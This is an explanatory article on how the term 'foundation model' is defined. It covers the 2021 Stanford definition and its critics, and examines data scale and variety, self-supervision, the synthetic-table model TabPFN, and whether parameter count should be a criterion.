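# What Counts as a Foundation Model: Data Scale, Parameter Count, Range of Tasks, and the Disputes over Them

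## What "foundation model" meant in 2021 and how size entered the definition

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that its developers train once on broad data and that they or others then adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in August 2021. People now apply it to the language models behind chatbots, to models that read tissue slides or retinal photographs, and to models of proteins and molecules. They disagree about what a model needs to count. One common reading, the three-part definition, requires a large dataset, many parameters and many tasks. The Stanford definition is looser, with no numerical thresholds and no mention of parameters.

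### The basic terms, with one example

A neural network turns an input, such as a tweet, into an output, such as the label "favourable" or "unfavourable", through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. A toy network may have a few thousand parameters, while GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion.

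The most direct way to teach a network the difference between praise and complaint in tweets is to label some tweets by hand and train it on those. With only 100 labelled tweets, though, the network has to learn both English and that difference from them, and it will probably do badly. To avoid this, the developer can pretrain the network on plentiful text, such as Wikipedia, before training it on the tweets.

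No one has labelled Wikipedia's sentences as favourable or unfavourable, so pretraining needs a different task. In self-supervised learning, that task comes from the raw data. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model", gives the example "I like ___ sprouts", where the network has to predict the missing word from the words around it. The hidden word serves as the label, so no one has to write one. Google trained BERT, its 2018 language model, this way. *Foundation models in ophthalmology* (Chia, Antaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method for images, which hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. Another method makes rotated or flipped copies of each picture and trains the network to match copies of the same original and distinguish them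 from copies of other pictures.

Guessing missing words is of little use in itself, but a network that does it well has learned to represent text in a way that helps with other tasks. It can turn any tweet into an embedding, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, and tweets with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Sorting the tweets is a downstream task, meaning one that comes after pretraining, and fitting the pretrained network to that task is called adaptation.

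The cheapest form of adaptation is a linear probe. It leaves every pretrained parameter alone and trains a simple classifier on the embeddings. If a tweet's embedding is x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀₀₀, the probe computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

and calls the tweet favourable when s is above zero. Training only has to find the 1,000 weights w and the constant b. Engelmann and Bernabeu (2025), in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data*, use the standard version, logistic regression, which also turns s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Fine-tuning costs more, because it goes on training the pretrained parameters themselves on the labelled tweets. With a model such as GPT-3 there is also prompting: the user describes the task in plain words, perhaps with a few examples, and no parameter changes at all. The choice matters when people compare models. A linear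 probe works only if the embedding already separates praise from complaint, whereas fine-tuning can reshape the embedding to suit the task.

The tweet example comes from Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models*, a review of models for medical records. They use it to explain why pretraining reduces the need for labelled data. A classifier pretrained on Wikipedia and fine-tuned on 100 labelled tweets outperforms one trained only on those tweets. Transfer learning, the general name for applying what a model has learned on one task to another, is much older than 2021.

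### The definition, phrase by phrase

Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as "any model that is trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" and that "can be adapted (e.g., fine-tuned) to a wide range of downstream tasks". Their examples are BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text.

"Broad data" refers to variety, but the phrase specifies no unit or minimum. Ten million photographs of the same kind of tissue, with the same stain, from the same scanner, would be a lot of data but not obviously broad. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on rules for the most capable models, proposes that data are broad if they contain material on many economically or strategically useful tasks. That standard would exclude most specialist scientific models. The paper concedes that both breadth of data and range of tasks are vague, perhaps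 too vague for a regulator to use.

The word "generally" in the parenthesis makes self-supervision the usual method but not a required one, so a model pretrained on hand-labelled pictures is not excluded on that ground. "At scale" is the definition's only reference to quantity, and "generally" applies to it too. Because the phrase qualifies "self-supervision", the natural reading is that it refers to a large amount of training, not to the number of parameters in the trained model.

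Taken literally, "can be adapted" includes models that no one has yet adapted to anything, which makes it hard to check whether a model qualifies. The definition also leaves the method of adaptation open. Fine-tuning is only an example, and GPT-3, one of the three models named, takes on new tasks through prompts.

The remaining criterion, a "wide range of downstream tasks", specifies neither a number of tasks nor a rule for deciding when two tasks are different. The extremes are easy to classify. *Frontier AI Regulation* contrasts large language models, whose range is plainly wide, with a model that only generates music. Most of the hard cases fall between these, with models that do many things within one field.

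The definition has no size requirement, although the surrounding text discusses size often. Bommasani and colleagues write that transfer learning makes foundation models possible and scale makes them powerful. They trace scale to better hardware, to the Transformer, a network design that uses that hardware well, and to much more training data. The throughput and memory of graphics processors had grown tenfold in four years. Self-supervision also contributes to scale, because the cost of labelling by hand limits how much labelled data anyone can pretrain on. They also compare GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, with GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a prompt alone, an ability that its developers had neither trained for nor expected.

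All of this explains why the models worked so well, but the definition doesn't require any of it. A small model with broad training data and many uses would satisfy the definition as written, though its authors might have doubted that such a model could exist.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" focuses on a change in practice. According to the paper, self-supervised language modelling was one subfield of language research among others before 2019, but afterwards nearly all the leading systems in the field were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT. The paper calls this homogenization. Improvements in a base model spread to everything built on it, and so do its defects. The name for these base models had to convey that other people would build on them.

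### How the authors chose the name

Two months after the report, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang explained the choice of name in *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), a post for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which houses the Center for Research on Foundation Models. The group first considered terms already in use. "Large language model" was too narrow, since the class included models of images, proteins and speech. "Self-supervised model" referred to one training method. "Pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining.

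The Stanford researchers then considered new terms, including base model, broadbase model, inframodel, platform model, polymodel, pluripotent model and universal model. Bommasani and colleagues explain that they rejected "general-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model" because these terms capture the many uses but don't convey that the model is unfinished and needs adapting. "Task-agnostic model" describes the training and leaves out what it means for applications. The debate took several weeks and included a tournament in which everyone at the centre could weigh in. "Foundation model" won, though Stanford HAI admits that it was not everyone's favourite.

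The argument for "foundation model" was about function. A builder lays a foundation first, and it is no use until something stands on it. Stanford HAI contrasts the term with "large language model", which emphasises the large collections of text, large model size and language-modelling objective that developers use to produce the model. The 2021 explanation therefore treats size as one of the features that the new term was meant to leave open. The post recommends keeping "large language model" for when a writer wants to stress scale.

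The group also deliberately chose "foundation" over "foundational." They thought "foundational" implied that the models supply fundamental principles. They also wanted a word that allowed for shakiness, and while people speak of shaky foundations, "shaky and foundational" sounds wrong. The report had already warned that nobody could yet say whether these foundations were trustworthy.

### The first critics

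The centre had held a workshop and invited comment. The sharp replies included one from Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, and a joint one from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, long-standing critics of relying on neural networks alone. Their objections overlap but have different implications for the definition.

The simplest objection to the term is that the approach was not new. "Although the term is new, the general approach is not", wrote Marcus and Davis (2021) in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, which dates the approach's momentum to BERT in 2018. Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, gives an earlier example from his own laboratory. His group took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and fine-tuned it on a smaller dataset, PASCAL, to build R-CNN, a 2014 system for finding objects in photographs. Malik approves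 of the method, but Marcus and Davis argue that calling pretrained language models foundation models is misleading, because the grander name suggests more than the technique delivers.

Bommasani and colleagues had already acknowledged that foundation models rest on deep neural networks and self-supervised learning, both of which have existed for decades. They wanted a new term because the old ones missed the shift in how people build AI systems and would mean little to readers outside machine learning. That is a reasonable defence of a new term, but it leaves the definition incomplete. The network under R-CNN was pretrained and adaptable, and the 2021 definition doesn't specify how broad its data or how wide its range of tasks would have had to be for it to count. Since the technique is old and neither "broad" nor "wide" has a threshold, the definition needs another criterion to separate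 a foundation model from an ordinary pretrained model.

Critics also objected to the word "foundation". To Malik, it suggested a foundation for AI research as a whole, on a level with logic, expert systems or probabilistic models. He questioned that claim, but allowed that it was perhaps stronger than the authors intended. Marcus and Davis argued that a foundation for AI should be as reliable as the hardware and operating system that programmers rely on when they write a word processor, which store files and accept input almost perfectly. They listed seven things it would need, including a running model of the world, reusable knowledge, common sense and the ability to reason about human values. They also cited failures by models of the time. When they told GPT-3 about someone who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, the model continued the story with the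 drinker's death. In another researcher's test, BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird".

Those failures came from models of 2018 to 2020 and are a poor guide to current ones, but the argument about the word does not depend on them. Stanford HAI replied that foundation models are foundations for applications, and that it neither claimed nor believed that they alone were the foundation of AI. It described them as one component of an AI system and said that existing ones were shaky in significant ways. This answers Malik's worry, but it is a weaker reply to Marcus and Davis, who had asked why anyone would call something a foundation while admitting that they did not know how good it was. The closest thing to an answer is that the name was partly a demand that people build and inspect these models with care, because so much would rest on them. Marcus and Davis also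 feared, as did the linguist Emily Bender, that the label would draw attention and money away from other research. Stanford HAI replied that it need not, and that many people at the centre also worked on other approaches.

Malik's third point was grounding, the connection between a model's words and the physical world. He holds that intelligence grows out of perceiving and acting, and he called language models "castles in the air" because they do neither. Stanford HAI agreed that grounding matters and replied that foundation models can have it. CLIP learns from images with their text, MERLOT learns from YouTube videos with transcribed speech, and PIGLeT joins a language model to a neural model of physical dynamics. CLIP and MERLOT connect language to sight but do not act in the world, so the reply answers only part of his objection. Even that partial answer depends on the term covering more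 than language models, which the Stanford researchers had insisted on when they chose it.

### From typical feature to condition

*Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025), a review for particle physicists, says that the Stanford definition in essence describes transfer learning, which is "nothing new". The review then gives GPT-3's scale as 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text and about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Scale was the obvious answer to this objection, because figures like these are a natural way to tell newcomers what changed around 2020.

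*Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022) was early in using scale to define foundation models rather than only to explain them. It quotes the Stanford definition in full, then uses a table to draw a "crisp distinction" between foundation models and earlier deep learning. The table describes foundation models as "very large", using a very large amount of data and adapting to many diverse tasks. It describes the older models as "medium-large", using medium to large amounts of data and adapting to a few similar tasks. These rows contain the three parts of the definition: model size, amount of data and range of tasks. Other rows cover network design, prompting, labels and performance. The table has no figures, so readers cannot use it to settle borderline cases. Schneider emphasizes scale for a reason close to Stanford's, attributing the models' success more to their size and the amount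 and diversity of their data than to technical improvements.

*Pathology Foundation Models* (Ochi, Komura and Ishikawa, 2024) also quotes the Stanford definition and includes a version of Schneider's comparison table adapted for doctors. This version changes the older models' "few, similar tasks" to a "single" task. That makes the contrast clearer but less accurate, because people had for years been adapting networks trained on ImageNet to other tasks.

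Other writers added size in passing. Wornow and colleagues, also at Stanford, restate the 2021 definition accurately, then add that foundation models "typically have significantly more parameters" than traditional ones, sometimes hundreds of billions. That was true of the best-known models. Chia and colleagues include size in the definition they credit to Stanford, writing that the term describes "a large AI model trained on vast quantities of diverse data". The 2021 definition had said "any model" and "broad" data. Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*, likewise introduce foundation models as "large-scale deep neural networks".

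*A new era in computational pathology* (Chanda, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit list of criteria. A model can be classified as a foundation model if it has four characteristics: self-supervised pretraining, training aimed at a general representation rather than one task, large and diverse data, and a large size, with parameters typically "on the scale of millions". Stanford's 2021 definition said only that foundation models "generally" use self-supervision, whereas this list treats it as common to all of them. The list also adds parameter count, but an ordinary image classifier from the 2010s could meet a threshold of millions, and large language models exceed it a thousandfold or more.

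In 2021 Stanford HAI, the institute that coined the term, described only the models' role as a base for many applications. *What are Foundation Models?*, an undated entry in its glossary, now explains that the term also emphasises their scale, "typically billions of parameters".

| Source | Data | Model size | Self-supervision | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues (2021) | broad | no mention | "generally" | wide range |
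| Schneider (2022) | very large amount | very large | yes | many, diverse |
| Wornow and colleagues (2023) | large amounts, unlabelled | typically many more parameters than traditional models | yes | broad range |
| Chia and colleagues (2024) | vast quantities, diverse | large | outside the definition | wide range |
| Ochi and colleagues (2024), adapted table | very large amount | very large | no labelled data | many |
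| Chanda and colleagues (2026) | large and diverse | typically millions of parameters | always | general representation, no single task |
| Stanford HAI, glossary | vast, broad, diverse | typically billions of parameters | no mention | wide variety |

Most of these authors qualify the parameter count with "typically", which suggests that they are describing the usual foundation model more than setting a strict limit. Problems arise when readers ignore that qualifier. Anyone who sorts models by a list like that of Chanda and colleagues must decide whether an unusually small model fails, and the list gives no rule for this case.

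The three-part definition has not replaced its rivals. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) also lists three distinguishing features, but they are broad data, self-supervision and adaptability, with no parameter count. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025) uses the same three but requires a model's evaluation to demonstrate its adaptability. It mentions a minimum of one billion parameters only as part of a proposed US law. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) defines foundation models by the breadth of what they learn to represent, and states that size alone does not make a model a foundation model.

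Some authors narrow the term to suit their question. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) treats usefulness on a wide range of tasks as the key property and analyzes only models that need no fine-tuning. The particle-physics review *Foundation models for high-energy physics* instead requires fine-tuning on a different task, after pretraining on a large amount of data with the intention of building a representation for other tasks. The same kind of task on a new dataset counts as a different task. The review's definition does not require self-supervision or any particular number or diversity of tasks.

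The effect of choosing one definition over another is clearest in lists of foundation models. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) needed such a list for *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, which measures how often scientists use foundation models. They noted that many definitions were in circulation and wrote their own: a pretrained model that takes substantial investment in data, computing and expertise to develop, and that others can efficiently reuse across a wide range of tasks. They kept 1,629 of about 2,100 candidates. The models on their list that scientists used most in the years up to 2018 include AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, image classifiers that predate the period in which Bommasani and colleagues place the start of the foundation model era. Schneider uses AlexNet as an example of the earlier deep learning from which foundation models differ.

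## Training data: how much and how varied

Later writers often merge the breadth and scale in the Stanford definition into one requirement, a large dataset. But a dataset can be large and have little variety, or the reverse.

A smaller training dataset can be more varied than a larger one, as two pathology models show. Virchow, which Vorontsov and colleagues described in 2024, was trained on about 2 billion tiles, which are small squares cut from digital scans of entire tissue slides. CONCH was trained on about 1 million images taken from teaching materials and open-access papers. By that count, Virchow's dataset is 2,000 times larger. But Ochi and colleagues, whose review compares ten such models, report that Virchow's slides all have the same standard stain, haematoxylin and eosin, whereas CONCH's images include other stains too. Both datasets cover more than ten organs, but CONCH's is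 broader for tasks where stains matter.

Collections of web text tend to become more varied as they grow, because additional pages bring in more subjects, styles and languages. But a hospital archive can grow for years without becoming any more varied.

Experiments rarely separate the amount of training data from its variety. Ochi and colleagues describe one in which researchers added a public collection of normal tissue to their own slides, and the resulting model got better at telling 43 types of cancer apart. The gain could have come from the extra images or from the normal tissue. CONCH's developers compared training on the standard stain alone with training on a mix of stains. The mix did better on 8 of 13 tasks, but the single stain did better on some classification tasks, so more variety does not always help. A test of variety alone would hold the number of images fixed and change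 only where they came from.

### Tiles, slides or patients

Quantity has a problem of its own, which is the choice of unit. Virchow's training set amounts to 2 billion tiles, 1,488,550 slides or 119,629 patients. All three figures describe the same data: the average patient contributed about 12 slides, and the average slide about 1,340 tiles. Ochi and colleagues give these counts for Virchow and three other models:

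| Model | Tiles | Slides | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 2,000 million | 1,488,550 | 119,629 |
| PRISM | not specified | 587,196 | 195,344 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1,300 million | 171,189 | more than 30,000 |
| RudolphV | 1,200 million | 133,998 | 34,103 |

Which dataset ranks as largest can depend on whether slides, patients, or tiles are counted. Ochi and colleagues call Virchow's dataset the largest collection of human pathology images, and it had the most slides of any dataset in their table. PRISM used fewer than half as many slides from the same hospital, but they came from 63% more patients. Virchow has almost nine times as many slides as Prov-GigaPath but only about one and a half times as many tiles, because Prov-GigaPath's developers took far more tiles from each slide.

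For predicting how well a model will do on new patients, the number of patients is the best of these counts. Tiles from one slide share a patient, a piece of tissue, a staining batch and a scanner. Another tile from the same slide adds something, since it has different cells in it, but usually less than a tile from someone new. Statisticians have a formula for a simpler version of this problem, estimating an average from grouped data. If each of N patients supplies m tiles, and any two tiles from the same patient have a correlation of ρ, then all the tiles together are worth

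n = N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For Virchow, m is about 16,700. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ρ is 0.1. Each patient's 16,700 tiles are then worth about 10 independent tiles, and the 2 billion are worth about 1.2 million. Cutting twice as many tiles from the same slides would hardly change that figure, while doubling the number of patients would double it.

A network learns many features rather than estimating a single average, and ρ differs between features. Cell nuclei vary a lot within a single slide, so extra tiles from the same slide help the network learn about them. The appearance of a rare tumour varies mostly between patients, so the number of patients matters much more than the number of tiles.

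For someone who wants to use a model at a different hospital, the number of laboratories and scanners behind its training data may be more informative than the number of patients. Virchow's slides all came from the archive of one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. RudolphV has fewer than a third as many patients, but its slides come from more than 15 laboratories in Europe and the United States. In general, the useful count is of whatever will be new to the model when it is used. Even that count will be incomplete if the developers started from another model's parameters, because the earlier model's training data contributed too.

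### The brain-imaging rule

Totals like these don't measure variety. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* has one of the few explicit rules for it. The reviewers had to decide which models to include, and under their rule a brain-imaging model counts as a foundation model if its training data contain at least one of the following:

- two imaging modalities, such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT)
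- two organs, one of them the brain
- two brain pathologies, such as tumours and vascular disease

A model trained only on brain tumours therefore qualifies if it takes both MRI and CT scans. A model also qualifies if it is trained on tumours of the brain and torso, or trained to outline both brain tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions.

A model trained on MRI scans from a million people with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, would fail the reviewers' criterion even if 500 hospitals around the world supplied the scans, because the data cover only one modality, one organ and one pathology. Including several MRI sequences, the scanner settings that bring out fat, fluid or other features, would not help, because the reviewers define a modality as the imaging technology itself. A set of 60 MRI scans, half of brain tumours and half of multiple sclerosis, would pass. A million MRI scans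 of healthy brains would apparently fail too, since they contain no pathology, although they would be good data for estimating a person's age from a scan, one of the tasks on the reviewers' own list.

The reviewers' general definition also requires "massive and diverse" data, so they might well reject the 60 scans as too few. But they set no minimum. Their rule gives a way to check variety but leaves quantity to judgement. That is reasonable for a literature search, because anyone can apply the rule from a paper's description of its data, and few people publish a foundation model trained on so few scans.

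The rule is too crude as a general definition of breadth because it ignores proportions. Adding a single CT scan to the million MRI scans would turn a failure into a pass. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and one of their measures would help. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each category, the effective number of categories is 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …). An even mix of two modalities scores 2, and the million MRI scans with one CT scan score 1.000002. Someone still has to decide what the categories are. Glioma and meningioma are different diseases but both are brain tumours, and the rule doesn't specify whether they count as one pathology or two. The rule also doesn't count variety in hospitals, scanners or countries, which the glioblastoma dataset has in abundance.

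### Whether labels disqualify a model

Self-supervision matters to the data criterion because it means the cost of labelling no longer limits how much data a model can train on. Ochi and colleagues estimate that labelling a pathology slide costs about $12, based on five minutes' work by a pathologist earning about $149 an hour. At that rate, labelling every Virchow slide once would cost about $18 million and take 124,000 hours, or roughly 60 years of full-time work.

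Training a network to sort inputs into a fixed list of categories rewards it only for learning what separates those categories. Bommasani and colleagues argue that predicting hidden parts of the input is a richer task, which may make the resulting model more useful.

These are good reasons for self-supervision to be the usual method, but some later definitions require it. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026), for example, describes foundation models as trained by self-supervision on large amounts of unlabelled data. A network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled pictures would not qualify under that description, whatever its uses, but it could qualify under the Stanford definition if its data and range of tasks were broad enough.

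The looser wording seems better. If a network was trained on labelled data, that is a reason to check whether it has learned anything beyond its label set. If it has, there seems to be little reason to exclude it because of how it was trained. A definition that required self-supervision would also tie the term to one period's methods. Bommasani and colleagues mention that self-supervision was dominant in the early days of deep learning, then lost ground for a decade as labelled datasets grew.

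### TabPFN, a model trained on invented tables

TabPFN is a harder case because its developers pretrained it entirely on synthetic data. It predicts one column of a table from the others, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, given income, age and past debts. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, presents it as a foundation model.

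Tables are hard to use for ordinary pretraining. A word means much the same thing across documents, but a 7 in a table could be a temperature, a dose or a number of children. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* notes that tables also lack an obvious self-supervised task comparable to guessing a missing word. Collections of real tables raise privacy and copyright problems, and there is a risk that test data will end up in the training data.

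Hollmann and colleagues wrote a program that generates tables instead. For each one, it first picks the number of rows and columns and a level of difficulty. It then draws a random causal graph, a set of variables connected by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable gets its value from the variables that point to it:

zᵢ = fᵢ(parents of zᵢ, εᵢ)

Here εᵢ is random noise and fᵢ is a randomly chosen function, which may be a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts values into categories. To make one row, the program passes random numbers down through the graph from the top. It then picks some variables as columns and another as the target, the column to predict. It may also distort columns, round values or delete some of them to imitate messy real tables.

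During pretraining, the network receives a whole table with the target hidden in some rows and predicts the hidden values from the rest. The loss for each hidden value is −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the correct answer, so confident mistakes produce the largest loss. The average loss over many tables is lowest when the network's predictions match those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner who knows how the program makes tables and has seen the visible rows. After pretraining, a user supplies a real table with known answers in some rows and blanks in others, and TabPFN fills in the blanks in a single pass without changing its parameters.

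One TabPFN training run used roughly 130 million tables, in about 2 million steps of 64 tables each. Each table had at most 2,048 training rows, 160 columns and 75,000 cells. The run lasted two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a later version, the resulting models were small, with 7 million parameters for predicting categories and 11 million for predicting numbers.

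Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 real classification datasets, with scores scaled so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and took 2.8 seconds. CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, averaged 0.752 with default settings and 0.822 after four hours of tuning. On 28 datasets where the target was a number, TabPFN's lead over tuned CatBoost was smaller, 0.923 against 0.875. Scaled scores can make a small difference look large when all the methods do about equally well, but TabPFN won on most datasets. The tests covered tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and Hollmann and colleagues expected methods such as CatBoost to do better on larger ones. The advantage also may not hold in every field. According to its title, the clinical comparison found that established methods matched tabular foundation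 models.

Hollmann and colleagues call TabPFN a "foundation model" because it can generate new rows, estimate how unusual a row is, produce reusable embeddings and improve with fine-tuning. They demonstrated each of these on a small example, but these abilities don't show that TabPFN's training data were broad.

TabPFN's 130 million training tables seem like enough data, but whether they are varied enough depends on what "broad" means. If it means material from many real subjects, TabPFN has none, and it would fail the proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation* that data should cover many useful tasks. If it means a wide range of patterns, TabPFN has a strong claim, since every table came from its own causal graph. The results favour the second meaning, because a model pretrained without real tables beat methods that users had tuned for hours on the same real data used to compare them. Real tables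 still influenced TabPFN indirectly, because Hollmann and colleagues chose the program's settings partly by testing on a separate group of real datasets.

TabPFN also fits badly with definitions that require self-supervision or unlabelled data. Hollmann and colleagues call it a supervised method, and every training table has a column of labels. But nobody has to write those labels by hand, just as nobody has to label the hidden words in language modelling, so TabPFN has the same practical advantage as self-supervised methods.

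The quantity of training data means little when a program generates the tables, because it can produce as many as its owner can afford to train on. If the tables contained only straight-line relationships, a network trained on a trillion of them would learn little beyond linear regression. Published totals are also hard to compare. The 2025 paper counts tables, while *TabPFN-3* reports more than 8 trillion tokens, and there is no simple way to convert between the two.

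The developers deliberately made the training data more varied in later versions. TabPFN-2.5 did badly on rapidly oscillating patterns, so for TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, they added better examples of these to the generator. They also added tables with spatial structure, tables that change over time and tasks that require extrapolation. The newest version, TabPFN-3.5 from September 2026, accepts up to 20,000 columns, according to the *Changelog* (2026) of Prior Labs, the company that now develops TabPFN. Prior Labs also offers Real-TabPFN-2.5, which had further pretraining on real datasets as well as invented data.

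Gene-activity data are a good test of whether the right kind of variety matters, because the tables often have thousands of columns and few rows. López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *TabOmics*, suggest that earlier models struggled with such data partly because their pretraining had included too few wide tables. They widened some of their synthetic tables during training. On 46 classification tasks, their model averaged 0.943 on a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, against 0.942 for TabPFN-3.5, and it scored higher on 32 of the tasks with about a thirtieth of the parameters. The averages are practically equal, which is impressive for a model that small.

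How to choose the mix in general is less clear. In *Mitra*, Zhang, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue that the central problem for tabular models has moved from designing the network to designing the synthetic data, and that the principles for doing so are still poorly understood. Their generator combines causal graphs with tables made by decision-tree methods (*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, 2026). In *Mitra-v2*, Kong (2026) credits an expanded mix of synthetic data for the newer model's lead among single models on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. But the new mix was both larger and more diverse, and the developers had also improved the training method, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety.

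## Parameter count: why it is used and why many reject it

Parameter count is attractive because it adds a plain number to a definition full of words like "broad" and "wide". Every neural network has parameters, and anyone with a copy of the model can count them, whereas data measured in tiles, tables and tokens has no common unit.

### The case for counting

A developer knows how many parameters a model will have before training it, because the number follows from the design. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI paper, gives a formula for Transformers that, for a network of the usual proportions, simplifies to

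N = 12 × L × d²

Here L is the number of layers and d is the number of values each layer passes on for each token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, lists 96 layers and a d of 12,288 for the model. The formula gives 174 billion parameters, close to the official 175 billion. No such formula exists for the range of tasks a model can do. Someone has to test the finished model, and people may find new uses for it years later.

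Larger models have also brought new abilities. The standard example is in-context learning, GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a prompt. GPT-3 was larger than GPT-2, but its training text had also grown, from 40 to 570 gigabytes according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), so comparing the two doesn't show that size was responsible. However, OpenAI also trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The larger versions did better, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the improvement was fastest when the prompt included a few worked examples. Since the amount of data was fixed, the gain must have come from size and the extra computation that a larger model needs.

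It is less clear that these abilities appear suddenly at a particular size. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, point out that an apparent jump can come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each word of a ten-word answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of credit, p¹⁰, rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump. Researchers have also tested few models between the popular sizes, which makes it hard to tell gradual improvement from a jump. If Rogers and Luccioni are right, larger models are still better, but there is no natural size threshold to use in a definition.

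Parameter count is also a rough guide to training cost. Training a language model with tens of billions of parameters generally takes hundreds or thousands of graphics processors, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues were already worried that the vast majority of AI researchers could not afford to train foundation models. Smaller models were a poor substitute for some research, because only large ones had shown in-context learning. Cost also affects whether a model becomes a foundation for others. If a model is cheap to train, anyone who dislikes it can make another, and its defects are less likely to spread to the rest of the field.

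### How well size predicts ability

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 language models on Japanese certification exams in accounting, tax and banking. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Yicai, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). It scored 79.9%, higher than seven of the other eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. But the models differ in much besides size, so the scores alone can't show how much size contributed.

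*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which covers literary and linguistic analysis, reports no significant correlation between size and answer quality among 14 models with published parameter counts. It reports a correlation of 0.56 only after adding three proprietary models with estimated sizes. But with 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant, so the 14-model test could easily have missed a real relationship.

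How much size matters may depend on the kind of question. Sugiura and colleagues found that most errors on the exams came from missing knowledge, and a larger network has more room to store facts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that the smaller of its two models, Flash, did worse than the larger, Pro, on tests of knowledge but achieved comparable results on reasoning when given more time to think.

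*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) has the finding that I would expect a defender of the criterion to cite.

One study compared 14 language models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, at predicting how people behave in psychology experiments. On the types of experiment covered in training, fine-tuning mattered far more than size, and small models did about as well as Centaur, an earlier model with 70 billion parameters. On new types of experiment, larger models did better, with no sign of levelling off. A foundation model has to be useful for tasks its developers did not plan for, so the result on new experiments matters more for this definition.

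### Cutoffs go out of date

In 2019, GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters made it a large model. By 2025, the smallest versions of current large language models typically had 7 billion, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of their use across academic fields. *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2023) finds no formal consensus on a minimum size. It describes large language models as typically having hundreds of billions of parameters, but cites another survey that starts at 10 billion. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) puts the usual minimum at one billion. These figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred, though the publications are only two years apart.

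A cutoff could instead rise as models get larger, but then a model could stop qualifying without having changed. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Yicai. If a foundation model needed at least a tenth as many parameters as Kimi K3, GPT-3 would no longer qualify, even though the model and the applications people had built on it would be the same.

### Models with two parameter counts

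In an ordinary (dense) network, every token passes through essentially all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Its active parameter count, the number used for any one token, is therefore much smaller than its total count.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mixtral 8x7B as an example. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. It has 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active ones. Those figures are enough to work out roughly where the parameters are. If S is the number of shared parameters, in billions, and E is the number in one set of experts across all the layers, then

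S + 8E = 47
S + 2E = 13

so E is about 5.7 and S about 1.7. The computation for each token depends on the 13 billion, but the computer needs all 47 billion in memory, because the next token may go to different experts. The guide also links the amount of knowledge a model can store to the total count.

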